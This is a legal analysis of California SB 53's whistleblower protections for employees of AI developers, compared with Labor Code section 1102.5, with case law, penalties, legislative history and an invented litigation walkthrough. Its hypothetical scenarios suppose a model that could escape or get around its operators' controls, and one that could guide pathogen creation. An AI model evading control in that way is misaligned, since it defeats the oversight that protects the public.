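Section 1102.5 has no damages clause either. Employees recover damages through section 1105, a one-sentence provision that the Legislature enacted in 1937. The California Court of Appeal explained this in *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc* (2015). Rosa Lee Cardenas, a dental hygienist, told the police that a coworker might have stolen her wedding ring at the office. Officers questioned the staff, and the dentist dismissed her because of the tension. A jury awarded her $117,768 for lost earnings and other economic losses, and the appeals court upheld the award under section 1102.5.

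Section 1105 provides that nothing in "this chapter" prevents an injured employee from recovering damages for a violation of the chapter. Although this wording doesn't expressly grant damages, the California Supreme Court treated it as a right to sue as early as 1946, and later courts have applied it to section 1102.5. In a case cited in *Cardenas*, the award included compensation for emotional distress.

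The phrase "this chapter" is a problem for an employee of an AI company because section 1105 is in Chapter 5, as Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1105* (2023) shows, while SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in Chapter 5.1. The employee could argue that the drafters numbered the new chapter to follow the old one, and that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally. But in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), "this chapter" always means the chapter in which the phrase appears, and references to any other chapter give its number.

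Section 1103, in the same older chapter, also weakens this argument. It makes any employer that violates "this chapter" guilty of a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $5,000 for a corporation, according to the text on Justia. If "this chapter" were read broadly enough to give an AI employee damages, every violation of section 1107.1 would also be a crime. Judges are reluctant to extend criminal laws beyond their text, so section 1105 almost certainly does not apply to a section 1107.1 claim.

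The employee has a better argument from general law. Section 3281 of California's Civil Code lets anyone harmed by another person's unlawful act recover money damages. Section 1107.1 makes retaliation unlawful and was plainly written so that the injured employee could sue. If an injunction were the only substantive remedy, an engineer who couldn't bear to return to the company would have nothing to sue for.

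The developer would answer that section 1107.1 creates a new right and lists the remedies for it, which are injunctions and fees. When a statute does that, California courts often treat the listed remedies as exclusive. *Cardenas* itself describes section 1102.5 as creating a right that judge-made law had not recognized, and protection for people who report catastrophic AI risk is newer still. But subdivision (j) makes the section's remedies cumulative with those "available under all other laws of this state", which conflicts with treating them as exclusive. A court would more likely than not allow damages, but an employee's lawyer would be unwise to rest the whole case on that prediction.

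Most employees will not have to rely on the new chapter alone for damages. An employee who reports that the developer broke the transparency chapter is also reporting a violation of law, so they can add a claim under section 1102.5 and use section 1105 to seek damages. Advocate Magazine also traces reinstatement and back pay in section 1102.5 cases to section 98.6, which does not mention the new chapter. The damages gap matters mainly to employees who report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law.

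### Lost shares

An engineer at an AI company may hold shares that vest, or become fully owned, in stages over several years. Dismissal usually ends the vesting, and the lost shares can be worth more than the lost salary.

Section 1107.2 does not address claims for shares, though a developer might quote it against them. Under that section, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage or property loss within the whistleblower chapter. The phrase about damage to or loss of property appears in the definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. A catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in property damage, and without section 1107.2 someone might argue that a crash in a company's share price after a cyberattack was a catastrophe of that kind. Section 1107.1, which contains the ban on retaliation, does not use the phrase.

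The transparency chapter supports this reading because it contains the same sentence, in section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, even though no employee can sue for lost pay under that chapter. So the sentence must have been written for the definitions. In any case, section 1107.2 governs only its own chapter, so it cannot limit damages under section 1102.5 or judge-made law.

Proving the amount is much harder because many AI developers are private companies whose shares have no daily market price. The engineer's expert would probably start from the share price in the latest funding round or in a sale of staff shares to investors. If the company's value has tripled between the dismissal and the trial, the two sides will argue over which date to use. The developer will also argue that the engineer might have left before the shares vested, and that shares from a new employer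 should reduce the loss. An early court order that keeps the shares vesting during the case would avoid most of these disputes.

Some companies' share agreements may also let them cancel shares that a former employee has already earned. Section 1107.1(a) forbids a contract that "retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing" information. That odd wording rarely fits the facts, but it would fit a cancellation clause that a developer wrote to punish protected disclosures.

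### Wrongful discharge and punitive damages

An employee can also sue without relying on either whistleblower statute. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed employees to recover damages when an employer fires them in violation of a fundamental public policy. Judges defined this tort, or civil wrong, but the policy must come from a source such as a statute.

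Cardenas's employer argued that her tort claim failed because a missing ring was a private matter. The appeals court did not need to decide the point because it upheld her award under the statute alone. An AI developer could hardly make the same objection to a report that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, since SB 53 puts the public policy in writing. An employee dismissed before 1 January 2026 would have to find that policy in an older law.

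The tort closes much of the damages gap for the engineer whose report involved no violation of law. But it is built around dismissal, so it is a poor fit for an engineer whom the company has moved to a dull project. The favorable burden of proof in section 1107.1(g) also does not apply to it. California's standard jury instruction requires the employee to prove that the protected conduct was a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal, which is more than a contributing factor. An employer that has proved the same-decision defense under the statute's stricter standard would probably defeat the tort claim for damages too.

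The main attraction of the tort is punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant. The employee must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Against a company, the employee must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for that conduct or approved it. A managing agent is someone senior enough to shape company policy, so a team leader who fires one person out of spite does not normally count. The chief executive's approval of the dismissal would meet this requirement only if the executive knew the real reason for it.

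Awards can be large relative to the employee's losses. In the California Court of Appeal case *Casillas v. Central California Faculty Medical Group, Inc.*, Tansi Casillas reported possible breaches of Medicare and respiratory care rules to her employer and then refused to take part in them. A jury found for her under two parts of section 1102.5 and on the tort claim. It awarded $131,200 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages, almost four times as much. The employer appealed the finding on her internal reports, which she had made in 2013, before the Legislature widened that part of the statute. Employees' lawyers plead the tort and the statute together to guard against such challenges, because a flaw in one claim does not necessarily defeat the other.

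### The $10,000 penalty and the $1 million penalty

Civil penalties are separate from damages, and an employee does not have to prove a loss to justify one. Retaliation against an employee does not trigger SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

The penalties in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code apply only to breaches of the transparency chapter or of the developer's own safety framework. The Labor Code contains the ban on retaliation and the duties to notify covered employees of their rights and to run an anonymous reporting channel.

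The bill's official summary describes a civil penalty "for noncompliance with the TFAIA", a name that section 22757.10 gives only to the transparency chapter. The summary describes the whistleblower rules separately and mentions no penalty for breaking them. But because lawyers commonly use "TFAIA" for all of SB 53, the summary is easy to misread as saying that a developer could face a $1 million penalty for punishing a whistleblower.

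Retaliation could lead to the larger penalty by one indirect route. A large developer's framework must describe its internal governance, and it might promise that staff can raise safety concerns without reprisal. If it does, punishing someone for raising a concern would breach the framework, and the Attorney General could sue over the breach. The employee would receive none of the penalty.

Retaliation that violates section 1102.5 carries a penalty of up to $10,000. National Law Review's *California Allows Attorney's Fees Award To Successful Whistleblowers* (2020) described the penalty as applying per violation to corporations and limited liability companies. Senate Bill 497 directs the money to the employee who suffered the retaliation. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent penalty, so an employee needs a valid section 1102.5 claim to collect one.

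The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) adds a little to these remedies by letting an employee sue for Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, after giving the state notice. An employee cannot use it to seek the $1 million penalty, which is not in the Labor Code. PAGA's list of serious violations includes section 1102.5, according to JD Supra. SB 53 did not add section 1107.1 to that list, but PAGA sets a default penalty, usually $100 per employee for each pay period, for breaches of Labor Code sections that have no penalty of their own.

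| | Section 1102.5(f) | Section 22757.15 | PAGA default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Retaliation for reporting a violation of law | Breach of transparency duties or of the developer's own framework | Breach of a Labor Code section without its own penalty |
| Maximum | $10,000 per employee per violation | $1 million per violation | Usually $100 per employee per pay period |
| Who can sue | The employee, or the Labor Commissioner | Only the Attorney General | An affected employee, after notifying the state |
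| Who gets the money | The employee | The state | 65 percent to the state, 35 percent to employees |

The default penalty is trivial for one dismissed engineer but could add up when a developer imposes an unlawful confidentiality agreement on its whole safety staff. With 50 covered employees and 24 pay periods in a year, the penalty would be $120,000. The employees' share would be $42,000, or $840 each. PAGA also lets employers correct many violations before the employee can sue, and a developer would probably withdraw the agreement as soon as it received the notice.

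### Whether the sums deter

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes and $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. The biggest AI companies take in many times more. Neither penalty would influence a company that expected an employee's report to delay the release of an important model.

Damages are larger but slow and uncertain. Wallen Lawson waited nearly eight years for a verdict, and a company with a strong same-decision defense may pay nothing, not even the plaintiff's attorney's fees. A company that considers only the money might therefore treat retaliation as an affordable risk.

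CalChamber's campaign against the fee clause suggests that employers do worry about these cases, since they would hardly have recruited 46 allies to fight a cost they regarded as negligible. An employer that is sued has to pay its own lawyers, its managers spend hours giving evidence, and its internal messages may be read aloud in court. A verdict can also damage the reputations of the people who decided to retaliate, even if the company barely notices the cost. And by the time a company punishes someone, the report may already be with the Attorney General, in which case retaliation only silences others and gives investigators a resentful witness.

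A heavier penalty would have drawbacks. If employees received a $1 million penalty for every retaliation finding, someone who expected to be fired for poor work would have a strong reason to file a report first. The Legislature could reduce that incentive by sending the penalty to the state, or by reserving it for cases where the employer fails to prove the same-decision defense.

The argument that the fixed penalties are too small is stronger. A $10,000 fine may matter to a dental practice, but it is hard to see why a company with billions in revenue should face the same maximum. Punitive damages are the remedy that best adjusts for a company's size, because California juries consider the defendant's wealth when setting them. But an employee can win them only with clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud at a senior level, and a careful developer will leave little written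 evidence of it.

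## The 2025 statute beside section 1102.5: what was copied and when both claims apply

A year before SB 53, the Legislature passed a bill that would have let the Attorney General sue AI developers for retaliation and seek damages, including punitive damages. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 omits that power and gives employees a right to sue that is copied largely from the general whistleblower law. Many AI employees can therefore bring two overlapping claims, and pleading only one can reduce their recovery or lose them the case.

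### From SB 1047 to the signed text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, put the ban on retaliation in the same chapter as the developers' safety duties and would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation of that chapter. A breach of the safety duties that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Retaliation that also broke the Labor Code would have carried only the $10,000 penalty from section 1102.5. The bill did not settle whether damages won by the Attorney General would go to the employee.

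The employee's position was weaker under SB 1047 than it is now. The bill let an employee ask for a temporary court order under the 2017 rules, but it had no clause on the burden of proof or the employee's legal fees. It protected reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and either could publish a complaint, with confidential details removed, if that served the public interest.

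The parts of Newsom's veto message reprinted in later committee papers criticize SB 1047's focus on the most expensive models, not its whistleblower clauses. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, started over in 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. Its March draft covered only whistleblowers and a proposed public computing cluster. The draft imposed no safety duties for the Attorney General to enforce, and it relied on employees' own lawsuits to protect whistleblowers. That probably explains why SB 53 dropped the state's power to sue over retaliation, although no reason appears in the Senate and Assembly committee analyses quoted here.

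The March draft already contained the clauses on fees, burden of proof and temporary orders. The California Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April by 13 votes to 0. Committee staff wrote that violations "may be remedied through civil or administrative actions", which helps an employee who wants to take a section 1107.1 claim to the Labor Commissioner. But they described the shift in the burden of proof as a rule for civil actions, which helps a developer who argues that the heavier burden does not apply before the Commissioner.

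By July the bill again included safety duties, now in a transparency chapter that only the Attorney General could enforce. The California Assembly's privacy committee proposed three tiers of penalties, from $10,000 for an unknowing, harmless breach to $1 million for a knowing breach that created a serious danger, or $10 million for a repeat of that kind of breach. None of these penalties applied to retaliation.

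The July draft also protected more people than any other version of SB 53. Its definition of an employee included board members, as well as contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. Another clause banned contracts that stopped outside testing firms from reporting dangers. In March, the ban on gag rules had covered a "rule, regulation, or policy", and the July draft extended it to contracts. The sponsors had told the Senate committee that broad non-disclosure agreements could stop employees from going to the authorities.

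In early September, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly privacy committee's second analysis. They removed contractors from the whistleblower chapter, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. CalChamber and two technology trade groups still objected that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive.

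They also objected to having a whistleblower chapter at all. They argued that existing law already covered AI and drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers may disagree about what counts as a danger. Their examples, section 6310 of the Labor Code and Sarbanes-Oxley, were weak because neither would reliably protect someone who warns that a model could help build a weapon. Section 6310 protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns corporate fraud.

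The amendments narrowed who can sue but hardly changed the enforcement clauses. Apart from the new terms "covered employee" and "frontier developer", the July wording on fees, burden of proof, temporary orders and appeals matches the signed text.

### The two claims side by side

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any employee, in any industry | A covered employee of a frontier developer |
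| What the employee reported | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a suspected violation of the transparency chapter |
| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
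| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then the employer's same-decision defense by clear and convincing evidence | The same, in a civil action |
| Temporary court order | Yes, on reasonable cause | Yes, on reasonable cause |
| Damages | Yes | Probable but unsettled |
| Civil penalty for the employee | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Attorney's fees | For a successful action | For a successful action |

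The two sections differ in which recipients they cover. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and an employee might naturally do the same. Because that office is a state agency other than the Attorney General, a report to it supports a claim under section 1102.5 but not under section 1107.1. The same is true of a report to a company lawyer who has authority to investigate but is neither a covered employee nor the reporter's superior.

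Luskin points out that SB 53 does not specify which Attorney General it means, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The ambiguity about the Attorney General is harmless, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The uncertainty about Congress is more serious for an employee who writes to a single senator. An employee who testifies about a violation of law at a congressional hearing has a good argument under section 1102.5, which covers testimony to public bodies that hold hearings.

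### What subdivision (j) preserves and adds

Under subdivision (j)(1), as FindLaw prints it, section 1107.1 does not "impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5", including the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of the transparency chapter or the whistleblower chapter. This rules out a developer's argument that the special law for AI replaced the general one, or that lawmakers who gave rights to covered employees meant to deny them to everyone else.

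The July draft had only the first half of that sentence. The words about other employees became necessary once the bill protected a smaller group, and they also help with reports that aren't about safety. A human resources officer who tells the Labor Commissioner that the company is punishing a safety researcher for a report to the Attorney General is reporting a violation of the whistleblower chapter, so section 1102.5 protects the officer. A covered employee who complains that the company never set up its anonymous channel also needs section 1102.5, because section 1107.1's ban on retaliation covers reports about the transparency chapter but not about the whistleblower chapter.

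Subdivision (j)(2) makes the remedies in section 1107.1 "cumulative to each other" and to those under other California laws, so an employee can use all of them. In one lawsuit, an engineer can get a temporary order under section 1107.1, damages and a civil penalty under section 1102.5, and legal fees.

The law compensates a person only once for the same loss. If a jury finds for the engineer on both claims and puts lost pay at $300,000, the engineer receives $300,000, not $600,000. The $10,000 penalty is added because it is not compensation. The court awards fees for the lawyer's hours once, even if the same work supported both claims. If a temporary order kept the engineer on salary for a year, lost pay does not include that year.

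It is less clear whether the engineer can recover both the statutory penalty and punitive damages. California courts have sometimes made plaintiffs choose between the two for the same act. The engineer could cite subdivision (j)(2) to argue against having to choose, though most plaintiffs would readily give up the $10,000 penalty for a punitive award.

### Three employees

A safety researcher works for a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, so the company has no duty to publish a safety framework. Tests suggest that one of its unreleased models could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The company has made no public statement about the risk and has broken no law. The researcher writes to the Attorney General and loses the job.

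Only section 1107.1 protects this report. If the lawyer pleads section 1102.5 alone, the company will ask which law the researcher thought it had broken. Without an answer, the researcher loses the favorable burden of proof, the early court order and the fees. Under section 1107.1 the researcher keeps all three but cannot seek a civil penalty and may not be able to recover damages, so it is sensible to add a wrongful discharge tort claim.

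If the researcher did suspect a violation, the report should mention it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, not just the large ones, so if the developer had publicly said the model was harmless, the report could have fallen under section 1102.5. The employee must have had reasonable cause to believe, when making the report, that there was a violation, and a lawyer cannot add that belief afterwards.

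The second employee, a product engineer at a large developer, has no responsibility for safety incidents. While preparing charts for the company's transparency report, the engineer sees a claim that outside experts tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and knows that nobody did. The engineer tells the Attorney General, and the company demotes the engineer a month later.

The engineer's claim here is under section 1102.5. A complaint based only on section 1107.1 would probably fail because the engineer is not a covered employee. The company may answer that SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Even if the exemption applies, the engineer needed only reasonable cause to believe that the statement broke the law.

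It is unclear which employees SB 53 covers. LawAI suggests that the group could include a company's information security staff, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. An engineer whose coverage is in doubt should plead both claims. If the same product engineer had reported a danger that broke no law, section 1102.5 would not apply, and the case would depend on whether SB 53 covered the engineer.

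The third employee is a safety engineer at a large developer that promised in its published framework to test for loss of control before every release. The company releases a model without the test. The engineer tells a manager that the company has broken its framework and that the model could escape its operators' control, and the company dismisses the engineer.

The engineer's report fits both laws. By suing only under section 1107.1, the engineer would give up the penalty and the secure route to damages. A case brought only under section 1102.5 would depend on whether the engineer reasonably believed that the company broke the law. If the jury decided that the framework plainly allowed the company to postpone the test, the section 1102.5 claim could fail, while the warning about loss of control might still support the section 1107.1 claim. Pleading both claims requires proving more facts,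 including that the company is a frontier developer, and does not protect against the same-decision defense, which would defeat both.

### Which earlier decisions carry over

When lawmakers reuse the words of an older statute on a similar subject, courts usually presume they meant to adopt the meaning courts had already given those words. The presumption rests on the idea that legislators know the leading decisions and would change the wording if they wanted a different result. A clear sign that they intended something else defeats it. The California Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Estate of Griswold* (2001), an inheritance case.

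The presumption is strongest for *Lawson*, a unanimous California Supreme Court decision that removed the need to prove pretext, because it interpreted the same sentence that the drafters copied three years later. The bill's history also supports the presumption. The sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that they were extending "essentially the same protections from retaliation" that already existed for reports of illegal acts. Developers can also quote that line to argue that the limits on the existing protections carry over.

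*Ververka*, under which the employee recovers nothing if the same-decision defense succeeds, is more recent. The Court of Appeal decided it in 2024, before the first draft of SB 53. But it was one decision of an intermediate court, so it is harder to presume that lawmakers regarded the question as settled.

The presumption is weakest for *Lampkin*, which denies attorney's fees in the same situation. The Court of Appeal decided that case on 8 July 2025, the date of the July version of SB 53. The fee clause had been in the bill since March, so its drafters cannot have relied on the ruling. The Legislature left the words unchanged when it passed the bill in September, but that is weak evidence that it agreed with a two-month-old decision. The presumption matters little for *Lampkin*, though, because the decision rests on the ordinary meaning of the word "successful".

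The employee's best reply is that SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that timely incident reporting is "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of risks. Employees will be slower to report risks if they can prove that a report contributed to their dismissal and still recover nothing. The court in *Lampkin* left the question of fees in such cases to the Legislature, and an employee could argue that the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally now answers it.

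That argument works only where the statute's wording allows two readings. A judge can't use a general instruction to delete "successful" from the fee clause, so the argument will probably fail against *Lampkin*. It is stronger against *Ververka*, because section 1107.1(g) doesn't specify what follows when the employer proves its defense. Even there, the developer has a good answer, because California judges already tend to read worker-protection laws generously and the *Ververka* panel still ruled for the employer.

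Trial judges will most likely apply all three decisions to section 1107.1 until a higher court rules otherwise. The instruction should be more useful on questions that no appeals court has decided, such as how much proof "reasonable cause" requires for a temporary order. This is another reason to plead both claims where the facts allow, since an employee who pleaded only section 1102.5 would not benefit if an appeals court read section 1107.1 more generously than the old law.

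### The September amendments and their critics

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of any safety hazard. SB 53 was the weakest in the comparison, and it also protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said it would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law.

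The criticism of who is protected is right. But a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, so Winshell's further claim that SB 53 protects reports only after harm has occurred is mistaken. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition is used to identify covered employees, who are responsible for the *risk* of such incidents. LawAI's objection that the danger has to be enormous is more accurate. A warning about a risk to 49 people would not qualify unless it also revealed a violation of law.

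Winshell also recalls that David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, warned a US Senate hearing in 2024 that industry lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may". That did not happen, at least in the enforcement clauses of SB 53. Both the July draft and the signed act provide that an appropriate injunction "shall be issued" on reasonable cause.

Section 1102.5 fills much of the gap that the amendments left. As LawAI explains, it protects any employee who reports that a developer hid a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework. Before 2026, much of that conduct broke no specific law, so SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to AI employees, even though it limited its own claim to a few of them.

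Protection is much weaker for an employee outside the covered group who sees a danger that breaks no law. According to Winshell, New York's new AI safety law leaves whistleblowers to the state's general statute, but that statute protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even when no law has been broken. California's general statute has no such clause, so CalChamber's proposal to rely on existing law would have left the safety researcher in the first example without a statutory claim.

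Contractors can bring neither claim, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find flaws. According to the September analysis, such testers and outside auditors would lose protection. A court might still treat some of them as employees. LawAI thinks people who work full time for one company on long contracts could make that argument, but someone hired for a two-week test could not. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to revise the law.

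## Bringing a retaliation claim in 2026, step by step

An employee can lose a good retaliation claim before trial by missing a deadline, signing a severance agreement or copying the wrong file. In an invented example, Ruiz is a safety engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco and earns $400,000 a year. She tests whether models can escape their operators' control, so she is a covered employee. On 2 March 2026 she writes to the Attorney General that the company released a model without a test it had committed to in its published safety framework, and that earlier results suggested the model could get around its controls. On 12 March the Attorney General's office asks the company for its test records, without naming her. On 13 April, six weeks after her report, the company dismisses Ruiz and 29 other people.

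Her report describes both a suspected violation of law and a catastrophic danger, so her lawyer pleads sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 together and adds a claim for wrongful discharge.

### What to keep and what to leave behind

Ruiz needs a record of what she reported, when, and to whom. She can safely keep her letter to the Attorney General, her dated notes of conversations, and the papers the company gave her as an employee, such as her contract, reviews and share agreements. For technical documents, a list of titles, dates and locations is usually enough. Her lawyer can demand the documents themselves once the case begins, and the company will have to explain if one has disappeared.

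Copying test results to a personal account is much riskier. It gives the company a reason to dismiss her that may count as independent of the report. The company may also claim that she stole trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The part of Ruiz's letter about the missing test fits that description. The Act may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

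Section 1102.5, the older statute, does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw prints it, has no such exception. A developer that dismissed Ruiz for sending secret test results to the Attorney General could therefore argue that the exception defeats her section 1102.5 claim, but it could not use that argument against a claim under section 1107.1.

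Ruiz should ask for her personnel file before suing, because the right to request it is suspended once an employee files a related lawsuit. California employers generally have 30 days to provide the file. Her lawyer should also write to the company at once, asking it to preserve chat messages, drafts of the layoff list and records of access to her reports. AI companies do much of their business in chat, and some chat systems delete messages automatically.

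If Ruiz had first used the company's anonymous channel, that would also have created useful records. A large developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses. These records could help prove who knew about the danger and when, but they might not show that anyone knew Ruiz made the report.

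### The Labor Commissioner or the superior court

Ruiz can complain to the Labor Commissioner, sue in superior court, or start with the Commissioner and sue later. She does not have to go to the Commissioner first.

Filing a complaint with the California Labor Commissioner's Office is free and does not require a lawyer. According to the office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*, staff first check whether the office has jurisdiction. An investigator then interviews the employee, usually two or three times, as well as the employer and witnesses, and can issue subpoenas. The investigator is neutral and gives neither side legal advice. Hearings during an investigation are rare, so the office decides most complaints from interviews and documents.

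If the Labor Commissioner's office finds retaliation, it can order the employer to reinstate the employee, pay lost wages with interest and remove negative reports from the personnel file. The employer has 30 days to comply. If it doesn't, section 98.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced by Justia, requires the Commissioner to take it to court promptly. If the Commissioner delays, the employee can ask a judge to compel the office to act. An employer that willfully disobeys a court order to reinstate someone owes that person $100 a day, up to $20,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company.

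The office can instead issue a citation. The employer may contest it before a hearing officer and then in superior court, where the judge decides only whether substantial evidence supports the hearing officer's decision. The employer must also post a bond for the amount of the citation.

The investigation has drawbacks for an AI engineer. The office keeps witnesses' identities confidential unless it needs to reveal them, but it warns that the public can request other information it gathers under California's public records law. Ruiz should therefore not attach sensitive test results to her complaint. She also could not control what the investigator asks the company. The office has a year to decide under the statute, but its past delays suggest it may take longer.

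It is uncertain whether the Labor Commissioner's office will accept a complaint that rests on section 1107.1 alone. Section 98.7 covers "any law under the jurisdiction of the Labor Commissioner". The California Department of Industrial Relations lists the retaliation laws that the Commissioner enforces, and its June 2026 list includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1, although SB 53 had been in force for five months.

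The list is not a legal ruling, and the employee has the stronger argument. Section 1107.1's rules on temporary orders refer to administrative proceedings and to review of the Commissioner's citations, and neither reference makes much sense if the Commissioner cannot hear these cases. Section 95 of the Labor Code also gives the Commissioner's office general power to enforce any part of the code that the Legislature has not assigned to someone else, and SB 53 does not assign the whistleblower chapter to anyone else. The developer could reply that the Legislature has created complaint procedures in other laws and did not create one here.

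Ruiz can avoid the dispute by citing both sections on the complaint form, since section 1102.5 clearly gives the office jurisdiction. An employee who reported only a danger cannot rely on section 1102.5. That employee can still file a complaint but should prepare a lawsuit at the same time.

Court is probably the better choice for Ruiz because she has large losses, can find a lawyer, and needs the company's internal messages. If she sues while a complaint is open, the Commissioner may close the investigation.

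### Deadlines

SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit, so California's general time limits apply. These differ by claim. For a dismissal, the time limit normally runs from the last day of employment, even if the company gave notice earlier.

| Claim | Time limit | Last day for Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | One year, or longer for good cause | 13 April 2027 |
| Civil penalty under section 1102.5, in court | One year | 13 April 2027 |
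| Wrongful discharge | Two years | 13 April 2028 |
| Damages under section 1102.5 | Three years | 13 April 2029 |
| Claim under section 1107.1 | Probably three years | 13 April 2029 |

A complaint to the Commissioner pauses the deadlines for filing court claims until the office decides. An employee who reported only a danger should not rely on that pause, because the developer could argue that a complaint outside the Commissioner's jurisdiction does not pause them. Filing in court within a year avoids every problem in the table.

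### Arbitration, severance and counterclaims

Many employers require staff to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. With section 432.6 of the Labor Code, California tried to stop employers from making this a condition of employment. According to the Department of Industrial Relations, a federal court has barred the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that section against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. That act covers most employment agreements at large companies. SB 53 contains no clause on arbitration.

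If Ruiz signed a valid arbitration agreement, she gives up a jury trial and the dispute may stay private, but she keeps her legal claims. Under the California Supreme Court's 2000 *Armendariz* decision, an agreement imposed by an employer must provide a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and every remedy available in court. The employer must also pay the costs specific to arbitration. Ruiz can ask a judge for a temporary order if the arbitrator's award would otherwise come too late to be effective.

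An arbitration agreement makes filing with the Commissioner more attractive. In *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop the Commissioner's investigation, because the Commissioner had never signed it. Ruiz could therefore seek a public investigation even if the company forced her own lawsuit into arbitration.

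The company may also offer money in exchange for a release, which is a promise not to sue. Suppose it offers Ruiz three months' salary, $100,000, if she signs within two weeks. Courts generally enforce a release of claims that have already arisen if the employee signed it voluntarily and received something extra in return. If she signs, she will probably give up her case, including parts of it she doesn't yet know about.

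A release cannot stop her from making protected reports, because section 1107.1 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected under that section or section 1102.5. The company could object that someone who signs after the last day of work is no longer a "covered employee". A court has good reason to reject that reading, because SB 53 requires liberal construction. Developers usually offer releases to people who are leaving, so the company's reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

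*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Section 1107.1 would stop such a promise from blocking a report to the Attorney General, but it would not clearly protect an interview or a blog post, because the press and the public are not among the permitted recipients.

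Companies sometimes countersue, usually for breach of confidentiality. A claim based on Ruiz's letter to the Attorney General should fail early, because California strongly protects communications with government agencies. Under the state's anti-SLAPP law, a judge can strike a claim that targets them and order the company to pay her legal fees. A claim based on files she copied is harder to dismiss, since the copying is separate from the letter. If the company alleges theft of trade secrets, it must identify those secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence about them from her.

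### From the complaint to the jury

Ruiz files her lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court and petitions for a temporary order on the same day. The order might restore her job or keep her shares vesting. So far she can prove her letter, the date of the Attorney General's inquiry and the dismissal a month later, but she has no internal messages. Under the definition of reasonable cause in the *Kears* ruling, that may not be enough. Her lawyer can ask the judge for permission to question a manager before the hearing on the order.

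A developer based outside California may be able to move the case to federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states. That would matter at trial because a federal civil jury normally must be unanimous, while a California jury can decide by nine votes to three.

In discovery, each side must hand over evidence and answer questions under oath. Ruiz should ask for every version of the layoff list with the dates of each change, messages about the Attorney General's inquiry, and records of how the company treated people with similar jobs. If the company disputes that it is a frontier developer, she needs its figures for the computing power used in training. A protective order can restrict the most sensitive records to lawyers and experts.

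Suppose discovery produces four documents:

- a January budget paper that planned to close the five-person project Ruiz worked on
- a February email in which the head of another team asked for one of the five, a colleague of hers, by name
- a chat message of 13 March in which the research director guesses that Ruiz wrote to the Attorney General
- a note of 20 March in which the same director turns down Ruiz's request to join the colleague's new team

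The company dismissed Ruiz and three others from the project, and the colleague moved. The two documents that help the company most date from before the report, and the two that help Ruiz most date from the eight days after the company learned of the inquiry. She also finds that the other team had two vacancies in March.

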